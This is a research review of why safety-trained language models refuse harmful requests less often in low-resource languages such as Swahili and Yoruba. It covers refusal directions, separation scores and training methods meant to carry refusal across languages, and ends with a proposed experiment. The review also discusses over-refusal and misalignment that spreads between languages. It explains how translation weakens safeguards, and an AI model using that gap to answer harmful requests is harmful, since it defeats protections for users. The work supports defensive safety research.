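Researchers can locate refusal inside a model by comparing its vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English requests of both kinds into 13 languages. Let $H_L$ and $B_L$ be the harmful and harmless requests in language $L$, and $x(t)$ the vector for request $t$ at a chosen layer and a token position near the end of the prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

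$$r_L = \frac{1}{|H_L|}\sum_{t \in H_L} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B_L|}\sum_{t \in B_L} x(t).$$

The directions that separate harmful from harmless requests were nearly parallel across languages, based on 128 requests of each kind per language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the languages' directions peaked around layer 12 of 32. So the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests differ in roughly the same way in English, German and Thai.

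Refusal directions in English and Thai can be parallel even if translated requests are far apart in the model's representation space. If every Thai vector contains the same component marking it as Thai, that component is in the averages for both harmful and harmless Thai requests, and subtracting one average from the other removes it.

The method may also make the directions look more alike than they are. In each language, Wang and colleagues dropped harmful requests if the probability that the model would start its reply with typical refusal words was below one half, so the directions reflect only requests that the model was already inclined to refuse. In a language where it seldom refuses, this filter leaves out the requests it fails to recognise as harmful.

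Describing refusal with a single direction is also a simplification. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* reports that one main direction strongly influences refusal, while smaller ones relate to features such as fiction and role-play.

### Close translations with different replies

General measures of alignment can miss a difference in refusal, as a model with only two coordinates shows. The first coordinate stands for a request's shared meaning and the second for its harmfulness. The model refuses when the second is above 0.20. A harmful English request is at $(1, 0.30)$ and its Swahili translation is at $(1, 0.10)$. Their cosine similarity is

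$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.10}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.30^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 0.10^2}} = \frac{1.03}{1.049} \approx 0.98,$$

yet the model refuses only the English request.

Retrieval would not normally reveal the problem. Suppose a third coordinate represents a different topic, and an unrelated harmful English request is at $(0, 0.30, 1)$. Its similarity to the Swahili request is only 0.03, so the Swahili request still retrieves its own translation. Retrieval fails only if the candidates include a harmless English request on the same subject. For example, if the Swahili request is about poisoning a neighbour's dog and an English question about keeping dogs away from poison is at $(1, 0.05)$, their similarity is 0.999 and the harmless question ranks first. Ordinary test sentences, such as those in FLORES, mostly differ in topic, so they rarely cause this failure.

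Refusal can also spread between languages even when their representations are not close. If the translation were at $(0.2, 0.30, 0.98)$, its similarity to the English request would be 0.27, but the model would still refuse both.

A more relevant measure would compare languages along the refusal direction itself. If $\hat r$ is the English refusal direction scaled to length 1, the gap for language $L$ is

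$$g_L = \hat r \cdot \left(\bar x_L^{\text{harmful}} - \bar x_L^{\text{harmless}}\right),$$

where the bars stand for averages. A language with a small gap gives the model little basis for refusing harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

### How well models separate harm in each language

Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance from the other requests in its own group (harmful or harmless) and $b$ its average distance from those in the other group. The score is the average of

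$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

over all requests. It approaches 1 for tight, distant groups and is near 0 for groups that overlap. The table compares it with the share of 572 harmful requests per language that each model answered.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Llama, answered | Qwen 2.5 7B, separation | Qwen, answered | Gemma 2 9B, separation | Gemma, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
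| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English has the best separation and the fewest harmful answers in all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation, rather than a different refusal direction, leaves other languages less well protected. The full table supports this less consistently. In Gemma, the rank correlation between separation and refusal is 1.0, even though four of the five separation scores are very close. It is 0.3 in Qwen and 0.1 in Llama, mostly because Yoruba has the second-best separation and by far the most harmful answers.

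Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's silhouette score to groups that are compact but poorly separated. This score depends only on relative distances, so shrinking every vector by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Suppose that in English, harmful requests average 0.30 on the harmfulness coordinate and harmless ones average 0.06, and that Yoruba has the same pattern at a third of the size, with averages of 0.10 and 0.02. The two languages then have the same silhouette score, but with a threshold of 0.20 the model would refuse the typical harmful request only in English. The gap $g_L$ would differ, at 0.24 for English and 0.08 for Yoruba.

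Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, measured how safety training changes the separation between toxic and harmless sentences in a model's internal representations. They compared models before and after preference training, using 5,000 sentences per language, half of them toxic. For Llama 2 7B, they reduced the last layer's vectors to two dimensions and calculated what share of the variance lay between the toxic and harmless groups. This share rose from 0.8% to 61.2% in English. It rose by 27 percentage points in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese.

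If the share is a fraction of the total variance, the distance between the two groups' averages in English grew from about 0.2 to 2.5 times the typical distance of a sentence from its own group's average. The comparison between languages is less exact because each language's sentences came from a separate dataset, and some datasets may contain more obvious insults. The two dimensions also account for only about half the variation. With ten dimensions and more models, Verma and Bharadwaj still found larger gains in English than in Chinese or German, and in Hindi some models separated the groups less well after training.

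They also tested pairs in which the harmless sentence was a light edit of the toxic one, often differing by only a word or two. Llama 2 still separated the English versions to some extent, but did not clearly separate the Hindi ones. These pairs resemble the dog-poison example, since the two sentences share a subject and differ mainly in harm.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* likewise traces failures to refuse in low-resource languages to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. The explanation is plausible, but most of this evidence is correlational. A model with poor Yoruba will represent many things about a Yoruba request badly besides its harmfulness, so weak separation may not be what causes the failure to refuse.

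### A loss that pulls requests together

Bu and colleagues tried to spread refusal by making the translations of each request point in the same direction. They kept the English DPO training and added a consistency loss, which needs translated requests but no translated replies. For one request in $m$ languages, they take the vector of the last prompt token in the final layer, pass it through a small linear layer and scale it to length 1. The resulting vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$, which measure how much of the columns lies along each of $m$ perpendicular directions. The loss is

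$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)},$$

averaged over requests, with $\tau$ a constant. If all the vectors are identical, $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{m}$ and the others are zero, which gives the lowest possible loss.

For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity $c \ge 0$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. With $\tau = 1$, the loss falls from 0.69 at $c = 0$ to 0.22 at $c = 1$. In the two-coordinate example, the English and Swahili requests have $c = 0.98$ and a loss of 0.25. Training could therefore achieve about 94% of the possible reduction in loss while the model still refuses one request and answers the other.

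In practice, the method changed behaviour a great deal. The table shows Qwen 2.5 7B's safe replies on a test of 180 requests in each of ten languages, and its unsafe replies on MultiJail.

| Measure | Original | English DPO | DPO and consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Safe replies, Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Safe replies, ten languages | 59.6% | 66.4% | 95.9% |
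| Unsafe replies, five languages in the training data | 17.3% | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Unsafe replies, five other languages | 8.1% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Knowledge test, English | 76.4% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Knowledge test, 14 languages | 55.2% | 54.6% | 52.7% |

Unsafe replies also fell in five languages outside the training data, which suggests that the loss did more than teach the model to recognise harmful requests in particular languages. However, these five languages started with fewer unsafe replies, and English DPO alone had already more than halved them.

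The Swahili gain on the first test probably overstates the change in safety. Bu and colleagues also tested *MPO* (2025), which spreads safety training by matching the reward gap between safe and unsafe replies across languages instead of matching representations. With MPO, only 4.4% of Qwen's Swahili replies counted as safe on the first test, yet 0.3% counted as unsafe on MultiJail. This may be because the first test's ratings also depend on whether a reply follows instructions, while MultiJail has a separate "invalid" label that can apply to garbled or irrelevant replies. Many of the Swahili replies that failed the first test may therefore have been nonsense rather than unsafe. On MultiJail, the consistency loss still lowered unsafe Swahili replies from 25.1% to 0.6%.

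The model also became more consistent across languages. For a typical pair of languages, its replies to the same request were both safe or both unsafe 97% of the time, up from 54% with English DPO alone. If replies in different languages were independent, the model's high safety rates would produce about 92% agreement. The other five points suggest that its few failures tend to occur on the same requests.

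Unlike most safety studies, this one measured representations as well as behaviour. The researchers averaged the similarities between languages over 20 test requests. English DPO left them about as uneven as in the original model, while the consistency loss made them uniformly high. But these similarities are only between translations of the same request. Like the loss that Mazumder and colleagues used on Hindi and English, the consistency loss would let all requests collapse to the same vector. Similarities between unrelated requests would show whether this happened.

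Such a collapse could also make a model refuse too much. If harmless requests end up near harmful ones, the model may turn both down and still get an excellent safety score. The main experiments don't include a test of over-refusal. The steady English knowledge score rules out a model that refuses everything, but a multiple-choice question about physics looks nothing like a harmful request. The real test is a harmless question on a dangerous subject, such as how to store bleach safely. A simple score would be

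$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}),$$

which is zero for a model that refuses everything and 1 for one that refuses exactly the harmful requests.

### Using alignment that is already there

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, relied on alignment that models already have. They calculated two silhouette scores at each layer, one with requests grouped by language and one with translations of the same request grouped together. They chose the layer

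$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \left(S_\ell^{\text{request}} - S_\ell^{\text{language}}\right),$$

where meaning most outweighs language. In Llama 3.1 8B this is layer 14 of 32, and in all seven models they examined it lies between 44% and 68% of the way up.

They trained a small classifier at that layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They then trained the whole model to refuse, with the classifier's output as an extra input. All the safety data were in English, Chinese and Korean. They used KTO for the refusal step, so ordinary KTO training is the natural comparison. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single replies labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. The table shows unsafe replies on MultiJail.

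| Model and language | Original | KTO | KTO with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 39% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bengali | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Swahili | 56% | 57% | 13% |

Ordinary training had no effect on Qwen's refusals in Swahili, while the classifier reduced unsafe replies by more than three quarters. But the classifier didn't help Llama on a second set of harmful requests in Bengali, where it gave unsafe replies 17% of the time with the classifier and 15% without it.

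The choice of layer for the classifier mattered. Averaged over languages and both test sets, 4.4% of Llama's replies were unsafe with ordinary KTO, 2.8% with the classifier at layer 14, and 8.0% with the classifier at the last layer. This fits the idea that safety training spreads best from a layer where translations have similar representations. A simpler possibility is that middle layers represent harm more clearly in every language, including English. Comparing the classifier's accuracy in English and Swahili at each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

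Yang and colleagues also found that the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with Qwen's Swahili score on a general knowledge test, then levelled off. A model that hardly understands a language has little shared meaning for the classifier to use. General ability in a language could therefore explain both representational alignment and refusal.

The alignment scores describe the models before safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method brought the languages' representations closer together. The method doesn't need to do so, because its classifier works with the existing representations. Average scores across tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation rose slightly for both Llama and Qwen, although Qwen did slightly worse in mathematics and conversation. The main results, like those of Bu and colleagues, don't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

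The two studies seem to disagree about which layer to use. Bu and colleagues got the highest safety rates when they applied their consistency loss near the top of the model, although middle-to-late layers were better for general performance in other languages. The best layer may differ because a classifier needs a layer where languages are already close, while a loss that pulls languages together at the top leaves no later layers in which they could separate again.

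*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) gives another reason to check several layers. In three models and eight languages, signals of harm were almost absent in early layers and concentrated in late ones. Llama had a few isolated peaks in the middle layers, while Qwen and Gemma had none. If refusal depends mainly on those late signals, a model could have high retrieval accuracy in its middle layers for a language in which it rarely refuses harmful requests.

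*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* examines whether harmful behaviour learned from English fine-tuning spreads to other languages through shared parts of a 3.35-billion-parameter model. If refusal can spread this way, harmful behaviour could too, so a developer who aligns languages more closely would have to test for both.

### An experiment that would join the three parts

None of these studies isolates the effect of code-switched training on both representational alignment and refusal. The small safety test of the Korean code-switching curriculum measured refusal but not representations. Bu and colleagues came closest with one of their baselines, a reproduction of SDRRL, which fine-tunes a model on its own English replies and their translations. They included some code-switched text in the data and measured both representational similarity and safety.

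Similarity between languages rose unevenly. The share of Qwen's replies that were safe rose from 6.1% to 64.4% in Swahili but fell from 93.3% to 57.2% in English, and unsafe replies on MultiJail barely changed. Accuracy on the English knowledge test fell from 76.4% to 31.6%. Because code-switching was only one of several parts of the training, and the training damaged the model in general, these results are not evidence for or against code-switching.

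A direct experiment could begin with a pretrained model that has had no safety training. The safety data would pair harmful requests and refusals with harmless requests on the same subjects and helpful answers. The experimenter would train copies of the model on four versions of the data, with the same requests in each and the replies always in English:

| Requests | What the version tests |
|---|---|
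| English only | How far refusal spreads without other languages |
| Each request entirely in English, Korean or Arabic | Exposure to other languages without mixing |
| English mixed with Korean or Arabic within each request | Code-switching |
| English with random Korean or Arabic words | Mixing without shared meaning |

The second and third versions should contain equal amounts of each language, so that they differ only in the mixing. Swahili, Bengali and Thai would be held out of all the safety data.

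At every layer, before and after training, the experimenter would measure the gap $g_L$, the cosine similarity between refusal directions, and retrieval on both ordinary sentences and matched harmful and harmless requests. They would also measure how often the model refuses each kind of request in each language. Detecting a fall in unsafe replies from 30% to 20% with 80% power takes about 290 harmful requests per language for each model, slightly fewer than MultiJail's 315. The experiment would also need several training seeds.

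If switching raises retrieval but leaves $g_L$ small, the result would match the two-coordinate example, where translations are close together but harm is still hard to recognise in Swahili. If $g_L$ and $J$ both rise in Swahili, switching has probably helped refusal to spread. If refusals rise equally for harmful and harmless requests, the model has only become more cautious. If only Korean and Arabic improve, the cause could be that the model saw harmful words in those languages.

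A second version of the experiment would keep code-switching out of the safety data. One model would first train on ordinary English text mixed with Swahili, and another on the same material without mixing. Both would then receive identical safety training in English only. Neither would be trained on refusals of harmful requests in Swahili, so any difference in their Swahili refusals would have to come from the earlier training. A third model, aligned to the same degree with a consistency loss instead of switched text, would help show whether the alignment itself was responsible.
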